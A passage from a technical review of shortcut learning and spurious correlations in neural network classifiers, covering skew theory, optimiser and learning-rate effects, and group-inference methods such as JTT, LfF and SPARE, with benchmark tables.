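Even without geometric skew, gradient descent takes a very long time to reach the largest-margin classifier. The simple two-feature task has an exact solution if we replace the log-loss with $e^{-\text{score}}$, which behaves similarly once the model fits the examples well. With agreement rate $a$, weights that start at zero and very small steps, the weights satisfy

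$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 2at) \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c - w_s = \ln\bigl(1 + 2(1-a)t\bigr),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size.

| Training time $t$ | $w_s$, $a = 0.9$ | $w_s / w_c$, $a = 0.9$ | $w_s$, $a = 0.99$ | $w_s / w_c$, $a = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 2.10 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 2.27 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 2.30 | 0.19 |

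As in the previous section, the spurious weight levels off while the core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of $t$. For an agreement rate of 0.9, reducing the ratio of spurious to core weight to 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{48}$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, the spurious feature's relative influence falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that a higher agreement rate slows the decline.

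In this example, the leftover weight on the spurious feature does no harm while the features keep their training values, because the minority score $w_c - w_s$ is always positive. It can do harm if the spurious feature becomes stronger after training. With a training time of 1,000 and an agreement rate of 0.9, a reversed background would change the prediction if it were about six times as strong as in training.

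To test for statistical skew in real networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every reversed copy. Duplicates don't change which weights fit the data, so they create no geometric skew. Even so, a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 relied more on the spurious feature after training with the duplicates.

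Giving minority examples more weight in the loss has the same effect as duplicating them. This can remove statistical skew, but it doesn't change the largest-margin classifier, so it leaves geometric skew unchanged. Longer training doesn't remove geometric skew either. Without either skew, linear models trained on these easy tasks don't rely on the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in other ways too.

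### Core features that the last layer underweights

The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier. Its inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute, which together form the network's representation. A network might therefore fail on minority groups even though its representation contains the core feature, because the last layer gives that feature too little weight.

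*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds. It tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Agreement rate | Test on ordinary backgrounds | Test on grey |
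|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Birds on land or water | 0.95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Birds on land or water | 1 | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | – | 75.2 | 95.5 |

With the background removed, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well. Even the network trained without minority examples scored 94.0%, so it could recognise the bird, but the background outweighed the bird whenever the two conflicted.

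The last row shows that not every loss of accuracy is due to a shortcut. A network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned the link between birds and landscapes, yet it lost 20 points when landscapes appeared. The fairest measure of the harm from the spurious correlation is the difference between the networks trained at agreement rates of 0.5 and 0.95, about 18 points.

These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so their bird features may have come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on Dominoes, a family of stacked-image datasets that includes MNIST-CIFAR. Each image shows the spurious feature in its top half (a 0 or a 1) and the core feature in its bottom half (another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle).

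Researchers kept each trained network fixed and fitted a new logistic regression to its representation, using data with equally sized groups. At agreement rates of 0.95 and 0.99, the new classifier was almost as accurate on the worst group as a network trained without the spurious half. At an agreement rate of 1, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group, but the new classifier still did well when the core images were digits or clothing, and less well when they were vehicles.

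Replacing the last layer in this way is also a practical remedy. Kirichenko and colleagues call it Deep Feature Reweighting and report that it matches or beats more complicated methods on standard benchmarks. It works better with held-out data than with the original training data, probably because the network has already fitted the minority examples it trained on.

Other results are less encouraging. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR with SGD at an agreement rate of 0.95. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0.81% to 71.04%, but the same network trained with another optimiser reached 84.66%, so SGD had left much of the core feature unlearned. With a ResNet-34 and an agreement rate of 0.99, refitting gave 47.60%, no better than guessing. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training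 Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

How well the representation captures the core feature depends on the network and how it was trained. Even where refitting works, the developer has to know which feature is spurious to build a balanced dataset. Refitting shows that the representation contained the core feature, but identifying it as the core feature required the new data.

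### How the amount of data changes the preferred feature

Collecting more data of the same kind can change which feature a network relies on, even if the agreement rate stays the same. Marty and colleagues explain this with the minimum description length principle. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples whose inputs they already have. You could send a model $p$ that predicts the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to recover the exact labels. The total cost in bits is

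$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the length of the model's description, which does not depend on the number of examples. The second grows with every example, and grows faster if the model predicts poorly. The theory is that a trained network uses whichever features give the lowest total.

Suppose there are three models (the numbers are invented). The first uses a shortcut. It takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 bits to encode each label given its prediction, which is about what a feature with an agreement rate of 0.95 would require. The second uses the core feature and takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus 0.1 bits per label. The third identifies which environment an example comes from and applies the relations that hold there. It takes 5,000 bits to describe but predicts every label exactly.

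| Number of examples | Shortcut | Core feature | Environment cues | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 | 5,000 | shortcut |
| 4,500 | 1,450 | 1,450 | 5,000 | tie |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | core feature |
| 40,000 | 12,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | tie |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | environment cues |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the core feature at 4,500 examples, and from the core feature to environment cues at 40,000. More data therefore makes it more robust at first and then less robust, because the environment cues may be useless in a new environment. The second switch happens only because the core feature doesn't predict the labels perfectly. If it left no bits per label to encode, switching to a model that takes more bits to describe could never shorten the total description.

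Marty and colleagues tested both switches with coloured handwritten digits and a small fully connected network. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always gave the correct label and its colour did so 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

In the second experiment, shape predicted the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour alone was useless because its relationship to the label was reversed between two equally common environments. Each image also had a watermark, one of 50 patterns specific to its environment, so colour and watermark together determined the label exactly. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data and fell as the network learned the watermarks. Using more watermark patterns delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

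The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all configurations. The predictions depended partly on the networks themselves, because the researchers estimated a model's description length by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature was informative and adding up the extra loss before it converged. "Simple" therefore means "learnable from few examples by this network". The result is still substantial, because it predicts which features a network will rely on from how it learns each one separately.

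The real networks also changed gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch between models that share no features. A network can pass the switching point and still keep some weight on colour, as the two skews would suggest. A developer also can't use the theory to determine whether a given dataset is in the range where the network favours the core feature, because the theory predicts the same choice in the shape world and the colour world.

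### Adam and SGD

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, works like SGD but divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones, which should help the model learn features that produce only small gradients.

In the logistic regression with the doubled spurious feature, one step of SGD made the spurious feature contribute 3.2 times as much to the output as the core feature. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so the ratio falls to 2. The spurious feature still contributes more because its input is twice as large.

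Vasudeva and colleagues prove a stronger difference for a small two-layer network. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one input, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent boundary that uses two. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they added a patch whose colour matched the class in training, then switched the colour in the test. A network trained with SGD scored 66.6% on the test, and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

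They also compared the optimisers on four standard datasets, using pretrained networks. For CelebA, the task here is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. For MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. For CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

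| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.35 | 76.04 | 71.95 | 73.44 |
| CelebA | 67.56 | 77.22 | 67.64 | 68.19 |
| MultiNLI | 65.92 | 71.18 | 54.38 | 67.21 |
| CivilComments | 62.89 | 66.25 | 43.72 | 69.64 |

Adam did better than SGD in every comparison, but the image results are weak. The difference on Waterbirds is no larger than the variation between runs, and the large gain on CelebA almost disappears with small batches. The biggest gain, on CivilComments with small batches, is partly due to SGD training the network poorly overall, as its average accuracy there was also more than 10 points lower than Adam's.

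Adam helps little when exceptions are very rare. On MNIST-CIFAR with an agreement rate of 0.99, a ResNet-18 scored 0.20% on the worst group when trained with Adam and 0% when trained with SGD. Adam did produce a better representation, since refitting the last layer raised the score to 71.37%, compared with 60.42% for SGD. Muon, which also strengthens weak gradient directions, gave no benefit in Yunis's experiment, but the agreement rate there was 1, so there were no exceptions to learn from.

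Vasudeva and colleagues attribute Adam's advantage to a weaker simplicity bias. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) report evidence that seems to conflict with this explanation in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They adjusted the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which are pretrained on captioned images. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on out-of-distribution images but were less robust to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

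The two studies define simplicity differently. For Chang and colleagues, a model is simpler if it responds more to coarse patterns in an image than to fine detail. Their out-of-distribution tests also didn't reverse a known spurious feature. Simplicity bias should help when the generalising feature is the simple one and hurt when it is the complex one. Neither result therefore settles whether developers should want more of it in general.

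### Learning rate

The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, can matter more than the choice of optimiser. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained many kinds of network, varying only the learning rate, until they classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Higher learning rates generally gave better accuracy, up to the point where training became unstable.

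Changing the learning rate shifted test accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST with an agreement rate of 0.975, the accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. A finding that a network "relies on colour" may therefore hold only at the learning rate the researchers used.

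In one proposed explanation, the network follows the shortcut early in training and gets the minority examples wrong. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these mistakes. The minority examples then dominate the gradient and push the network away from the shortcut.

A two-class calculation shows how strong this effect can be. At an agreement rate of 0.975, there are 39 majority examples for each minority example. Suppose the network gives majority examples a score of $k$ and minority examples a score of $-k$. When $k$ is 3.66, the network's confidence matches the agreement rate, and the minority examples supply half of the total pull, as in the previous section. If a large step raises $k$ to 5, their share rises to 79%, and at 10 it is 99.8%.

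The evidence for this explanation is mostly correlational. Across learning rates, test accuracy closely followed the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. In a ResNet-18 trained with a high learning rate, nearly all the units that responded mainly to digit shape after about ten steps still did so at the end, while units that responded mainly to colour often changed.

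An earlier explanation was that large learning rates bring the average losses of the majority and minority groups closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found that this does not always happen, because on two datasets the losses were closer at the low learning rate, though only slightly on Colored MNIST. They describe their own account as far from complete.

### Data order

Training normally shuffles the examples, so majority and minority examples arrive together from the start. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another order would help learners get past a simple rule. In the study, 207 people classified pictures of bugs that varied in three features. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's sequence of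 240 pictures.

All learners saw the same number of exceptions, but at different times. In the simple-to-complex order, the share of exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last. In the complex-to-simple order it fell from half to none, and in the control order it stayed at a quarter. The table gives the percentage of learners who had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the end.

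| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Constant mix | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Complex to simple | 19.4 | 29.2 |

Starting with only rule-following examples entrenched the rule at first, as gradient starvation might suggest, and the networks' accuracy on exceptions fell to about 22%. But the later blocks contained many exceptions, which the networks now got wrong, and such mistakes produce large gradients. In the last block, the rule was right only half the time.

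The order of the examples could also matter just because learners remember recent ones better. As a check, every network ended its training with the same mixed block. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The harm from the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so it came from forgetting.

Earlier learning also mattered. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, some first learned a task that needed one feature and others an XOR task that needed two. Both people and networks gained more from the simple-to-complex order after the one-feature task. For networks, the gain on exceptions was 5.1 points after the one-feature task and 1.8 after XOR. The one-feature task had left the networks' representations almost one-dimensional, so they had more to relearn. When the researchers froze the hidden layer, the type of earlier task no longer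 made a difference.

The networks had only 32 hidden units and received eight distinct inputs. Rubruck and colleagues note that ordering the data does not reliably help deep networks. The rule was also not spurious in the sense used here, because its relation to the label was the same in the test. With real data, a developer who wants to show the exceptions last has to know which examples are exceptions.

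### Failure without a spurious correlation

The failures described so far all involve features that predicted the label in training. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that networks can also learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside the predictive ones. They prove that this can happen in two-layer networks trained by SGD, and that it makes the networks fail when the data change.

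The first section's claim that a feature which predicts nothing in training would do no harm is true of logistic regression but not of networks with hidden units. Suppose half of the waterbird pictures and half of the landbird pictures are bright, and brightness is coded as 1 or 0. The average of label times brightness is zero, so in logistic regression with all weights at zero, the gradient on the brightness weight is also zero. Now suppose a network has a hidden unit that raises the score for "waterbird" and has come to respond only to waterbird pictures. Only those pictures affect the unit's weights, and among them the average is 0.5. The unit therefore becomes more sensitive to brightness, and its output changes if the pictures it receives after training are much brighter or darker.

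Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce the representation of another network that generalised out of distribution. The copy still failed to generalise, because it could match that representation on the training data while computing something different on other inputs.

Nagarajan and colleagues had found similar failures. They gave most pictures of cats and dogs a blue tint and the rest a green one, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were green. In another test, they added a line, like one caused by a camera fault, to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points when they made the line brighter at test time.

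The two papers differ on what causes such failures. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the cat and dog result to a spurious correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which no one would notice by looking. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues show that a network can fail without any spurious correlation. A network could therefore still fail under new conditions even if its developer balanced the data perfectly with respect to every known spurious feature.

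## Methods that try to detect spurious features from the training run

Most remedies for a shortcut start from the minority examples, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, but a developer without group labels doesn't know which examples these are. If a network learns the background first, it initially misclassifies the waterbirds on land. Several methods therefore use early training behaviour to guess which examples are exceptions, and then give those examples more weight. They assume that whatever a network learns early and easily is spurious.

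### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version, known as JTT:

1. Train a network by ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the training data), stopping while it still makes mistakes on the training set.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Train a new network on data in which each example from the error set appears $u$ times and every other example once.

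JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on the CelebA hair-colour task. Group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

The researchers then used the group labels to see which Waterbirds images JTT had picked out. The shares below are calculated from the rates they report.

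| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so it caught most of the worst group. But more than half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. So part of JTT's gain comes from showing the network more waterbirds of any kind, rather than from correcting its use of the background.

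JTT also worked well on Waterbirds only when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs, and less well outside that range. A network trained too briefly makes mistakes of all kinds, and one trained too long has memorised the exceptions. The error set also has to stay fixed for long enough while the new network trains. Updating it every 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, whereas updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%.

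### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), the two-network method from Nam and colleagues, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one.

The biased network uses a different loss. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the correct label, its loss on that example is

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual log-loss gradient by $p^q$, so examples that the network gets wrong have less influence. With the ordinary log-loss, an example with $p = 0.1$ pulls on the output nine times as hard as one with $p = 0.9$. With $q = 0.7$, it pulls only about twice as hard.

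Minority examples normally stop a network from becoming too confident in a shortcut, and the new loss weakens that brake. With the log-loss, a network that uses only a spurious feature settles at a majority score of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. Setting the total pull to zero under the new loss gives

$$\frac{1}{1-q}\,\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For an agreement rate of 0.95 and $q = 0.7$, the score rises from 2.9 to 9.8.

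At each step, the main network weights every example by

$$\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_M},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's log-loss on the example and $\ell_M$ is the main network's. If the main network is still guessing, with a loss of 0.7, an example on which the biased network has a loss of 3 gets a weight of 0.81. An example on which the biased network has a loss of 0.05 gets 0.07.

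On coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35.34% to 63.39% when the agreement rate was 0.995, and from 77.63% to 85.39% when it was 0.95. The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% for LfF and 72.6% for ERM.

### SPARE

JTT finds only examples that the network gets wrong, so it can miss minority examples that the network classifies correctly. In the logistic regression with both features coded as +1 or −1 and an agreement rate of 0.9, majority examples score 0.9 after one step and minority examples score 0.1. The model classifies all of them correctly, so JTT's error set would be empty even though the scores separate the two groups.

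SPARE uses the scores themselves. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network by ERM for a very short time, usually one or two epochs if it is pretrained.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs. A standard measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number.
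3. Train with batches that sample examples from small clusters more often. In the basic form, an example's weight is one divided by the size of its cluster.

The method rests on a theorem about two-layer networks, which behave almost like linear models early in training. At that stage, the spurious feature's contribution to the output for a class grows in proportion to

$$\lVert v_s \rVert^2\,\frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{other}}}{n}.$$

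Here $\lVert v_s \rVert$ is the strength of the feature in the input, $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of examples in the class that have the feature, and $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number in the other class that have it. Majority and minority examples separate if this quantity is large compared with the noise.

SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ERM, and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 47.7%. Better grouping explains only part of the improvement, and the rest came from SPARE's sampling. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with JTT's way of repeating examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, compared with 83.1% for JTT with its own error set.

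The experiments also included UrbanCars, a dataset where two spurious features, the background and a nearby object, both usually match the type of car. JTT tended to reduce reliance on one feature while increasing reliance on the other. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 28.4% for ERM and 76.9% for SPARE.

### Memorisation-guided selection

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) removes data instead of reweighting it. They argue that a single difficulty score per image mostly reflects the background, so a common kind of bird on an unusual background gets scored as hard and an unusual bird on a common background as easy. Their method therefore computes two scores.

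The method first trains a biased network. After each epoch, an example with loss $\ell_i$ receives the weight $\exp(-\ell_i/m)$ for the next epoch, where $m$ is the median loss, so easier examples count for more. The method then freezes this network and trains a core network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the core network's outputs. The core network therefore starts with a small error on examples where the biased network gives the right label a probability of 0.95, and a large error where that probability is only 0.05.

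Each example's spurious score is its average loss over the biased network's training, and its core score is its average loss over the core network's training. Average loss is a substitute for a memorisation score, which measures how much a network's success on an example depends on having trained on it, and it takes less compute.

The method clusters the examples by their losses under the biased network. It first selects those with high spurious scores, which are probably exceptions, then fills the remaining places with other examples. When the selection is small, it spreads these other examples across the range of core scores to keep the data varied. It then trains an ordinary network on the selection by ERM.

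With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, or about 480 images, worst-group accuracy was 91.91%, compared with 81.15% for class-balanced ERM on the full dataset. Average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%. Using 10% suits Waterbirds because the dataset has about 240 minority images, and they would make up half of a selection that included them all. But the method also raised worst-group accuracy from 56.61% to 83.37% on coloured digits with an agreement rate of 0.995, where exceptions could make up at most 5% of the selection.

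### Prediction depth

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) look at the layers of the network instead of the loss. At each layer, they predict an image's label by a vote among the training images with the most similar activations. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the predicted label no longer changes. An image with a low prediction depth needs little computation, so a large peak at early layers in the distribution of prediction depths suggests that the network is using a very easy feature.

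As a demonstration, they trained a network on handwritten Japanese characters with a white patch whose position indicated the class. The mean prediction depth was 1.06, compared with 5.25 without the patch. The network trained with the patch classified about 8% of the original characters correctly, compared with about 98% for the network trained without it.

They then tested a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Peaks appeared at layers 4 and 40 after one epoch and stayed almost constant for the rest of training. A visualisation of the image regions that most affected the output highlighted irrelevant artefacts and chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. A check with annotated images supported this. The network ranked a random patient with pneumothorax above a random healthy one 94% of the time when the patients with pneumothorax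 had drains, but only 74% of the time when they did not.

Unlike the other methods, prediction depth changes neither the data nor the network, so it has no worst-group accuracy of its own. A person has to judge whether an early peak is suspicious, based on how hard the task should be. Detecting a collapsed lung is difficult even for radiologists, so an early peak is suspicious there. Telling a handwritten 0 from a 1 is easy, and the mean depth for that task was only 2.2 even without a spurious feature.

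Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its link with the label makes the task harder for the model. This definition measures how much the feature helps the model, but it does not show that the feature is spurious, because breaking the link between the label and the bird, the intended feature in Waterbirds, would also make the task harder.

### When the core feature is the easy one

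These methods need the spurious feature to take the lead early in training. Fazla and Hashemi state the condition for very wide networks, with $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ for the strengths of the spurious and core features and $a$ for the agreement rate:

$$\beta_s\,(2a - 1) > \beta_c.$$

They prove that if this condition holds, the expected loss early in training is better than guessing for every majority example and worse than guessing for every minority example. In the logistic regression, a feature's strength is the square of its scale, so doubling the spurious feature's scale makes it four times as strong. With an agreement rate of 0.9, the doubled feature meets the condition, since 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 is greater than 1. At equal scale the left side is only 0.8, so the condition fails, which is why JTT's error set was empty.

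Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, derive a similar condition for a small convolutional network in which a weight's growth is proportional to its square. Small differences in growth rate then produce very large differences between weights. If two weights start equal and one has a 10% lower growth rate, it has grown only about tenfold when the other has grown without limit. By the same argument, the network learns the core feature first if that feature is stronger, even when the groups are very unequal in size.

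Experiments support this. Murali and colleagues trained networks on stacked images in which both halves always matched the label, then tested the networks on images with the spurious top half blanked out. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths.

| Spurious top half | Core bottom half | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Planes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
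| Planes and cars (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |

The networks relied on whichever half was easier, although both halves predicted the label perfectly. Nam and colleagues found the same when they repeated their swap of digit and colour on CIFAR-10 photographs, with each kind of object usually given its own type of corruption. Training on the biased data lowered accuracy on a balanced test set from 80.00% to 22.72% when the task was to name the object, but only from 99.62% to 98.34% when the task was to name the corruption.

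The loss curves also differed. When the object was the target, the loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on majority examples was near zero. When the corruption was the target, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. A method that looks for a gap between the curves would find none in the second case, but that does no harm because the network is already using the core feature.

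These methods can do harm when the core feature is easy to learn but sometimes wrong. In the pooled data of the shape and colour worlds, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75%. If JTT's first network follows colour, the error set is the 15% of examples where colour is wrong. Repeating these examples 5.7 times makes colour match the label only half the time, while shape still matches it 75% of the time, so the new network follows shape. Accuracy after the change of conditions then rises from 10% to 75% in the shape world but falls from 85% to 10% in the colour world. LfF and EIIL likewise did worse than ERM on MCOLOR.

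### When the network learns both features together

Early mistakes also become uninformative if the network learns neither feature clearly before the other. Qiu and colleagues tested this with staircase functions, which a network learns one step at a time. They used a spurious staircase of degree 10, a core staircase of degree 14, an agreement rate of 0.9 and 60,000 training examples. They also built a difficult dataset of stacked images, with cats and dogs as the core feature, trucks and cars as the spurious feature, and an agreement rate of 0.95.

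For example, suppose a half-trained network gets 60% of minority examples wrong, but also 20% of majority examples, because it has learned only the early steps of the core feature. At an agreement rate of 0.9, majority examples make up three quarters of the error set, so giving that set more weight mostly emphasises examples in which the spurious feature predicts the correct label.

The researchers stopped training after every epoch, used JTT and SPARE to infer the minority group, and compared the result with the true group. They measured the overlap as the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in either. On both difficult datasets, the overlap was below 0.5 at every epoch. Even with the groups from the best epoch, giving the inferred minority examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy, which was 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the images. On parity functions,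 where the network clearly learns the spurious feature first, both methods identified the minority group well.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the overlap. JTT helped on Waterbirds even though the overlap between its error set and the minority groups was only about 0.3, by the figures above. A method can benefit from a rough selection of examples as long as minority examples are much more common in it than in the full dataset.

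Qiu and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks favour these methods because the spurious features in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features. Results from Fazla and Hashemi support this. They trained networks on the 10% of examples with the highest scores on EL2N, an existing measure of difficulty. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.13%, compared with 62.15% for a random 10%. On MetaShift, a collection of photographs taken in different contexts, it was 35.19%, compared with 65.97% for a random selection. Success on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere. Li, Liu and Ren (2025) also warn in *Let Samples Speak* that methods based on assumptions such as simplicity bias may perform poorly on real data.

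### Group labels in the validation data

JTT and LfF do not use group labels in training, but in the experiments above the researchers chose the settings by training many networks and keeping the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Liu and colleagues also report results for choosing by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

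| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without group labels for validation, JTT does no better on Waterbirds than ERM, which Bayat and colleagues list at 66.4% under the same restriction, and LfF does much worse. Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which let the first network memorise the exceptions that the method needs to find.

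JTT needs few group labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), it still reached 86.9%, and with half as many images it reached 76.0%. This makes sense, because a developer may need very little extra information. In the shape and colour worlds, the training data leave open only whether colour or shape is spurious. Setting $u$ to 1 turns JTT into ERM, so a developer with group-labelled validation data can train with $u = 1$ and with a larger $u$, then keep the better network. This would give a good result in either world, but the choice would depend on the validation data.

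SPARE needs less tuning because its theory limits the search to the first few epochs. But in the benchmark experiments, Yang and colleagues chose the epoch by how well the clusters matched validation groups. Other remedies depend more on group labels, which are required by all but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

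### Results without any group labels

Some methods have improved on ERM without using group labels at any stage. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids having to choose when to stop by waiting until training has finished. By then the network fits every training example, so the loss no longer separates the groups. But it fits majority examples through a shared rule and minority examples through details of the individual images. Applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs therefore changes the predictions for minority examples far more often. Rebalancing the data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups.

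This method still treats the shared rule as the spurious one, although it does not assume that the network learns the spurious feature first. In the colour world, it would pick out the examples that break the colour rule, as JTT does.

The memorisation-guided method is also listed as using no group labels for training or validation. Yang and colleagues report 76.2% on Waterbirds for GEORGE, an older method that clusters a trained network's representations and needs no group labels either. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) improves on ERM and GEORGE on almost every benchmark it uses, though on one dataset it does worse than methods that have group labels for validation.

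Gains are hard to compare across papers because the baselines differ so much. With balanced classes, ERM scored 62.8% on Waterbirds in the SPARE experiments and 81.15% in the memorisation-guided experiments, a gap larger than many methods' gains over ERM. Published figures for the same method also vary. On coloured digits with an agreement rate of 0.995, Yang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 0% for LfF, while Fazla and Hashemi list 77.0%.

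Knowledge of the spurious feature can also enter through the choice of benchmark. Researchers know that the background is spurious in Waterbirds, and a method that removed a core feature instead would score badly there and probably go unpublished. Publication therefore favours methods that remove easy features, even among those that use no group labels.

### Flags, reweighting and verdicts

The best-supported use of these signals is to flag something for a person to inspect. Yang and colleagues tried this with SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious features. They inspected the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and found one of insects on green leaves. The network was also mistaking many frogs for insects. They judged for themselves that a leaf shouldn't count as evidence of an insect, then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure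 the effect. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%.

Automatic reweighting is reasonable under narrower conditions. The training data must contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, the network must learn the spurious feature clearly before the core one, and the developer must have reason to think that easy features are unwanted in the task. Mislabelled examples should also be rare. Nam and colleagues note that networks learn randomly labelled examples late, as they do minority examples, so a method that emphasises early mistakes would emphasise labelling errors too. A developer can check some of these conditions by inspecting the examples a method selects.

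By the impossibility theorem that Lin and colleagues proved, no training signal can support an automatic verdict that a feature is spurious.

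## What held-out data reveal and what they miss

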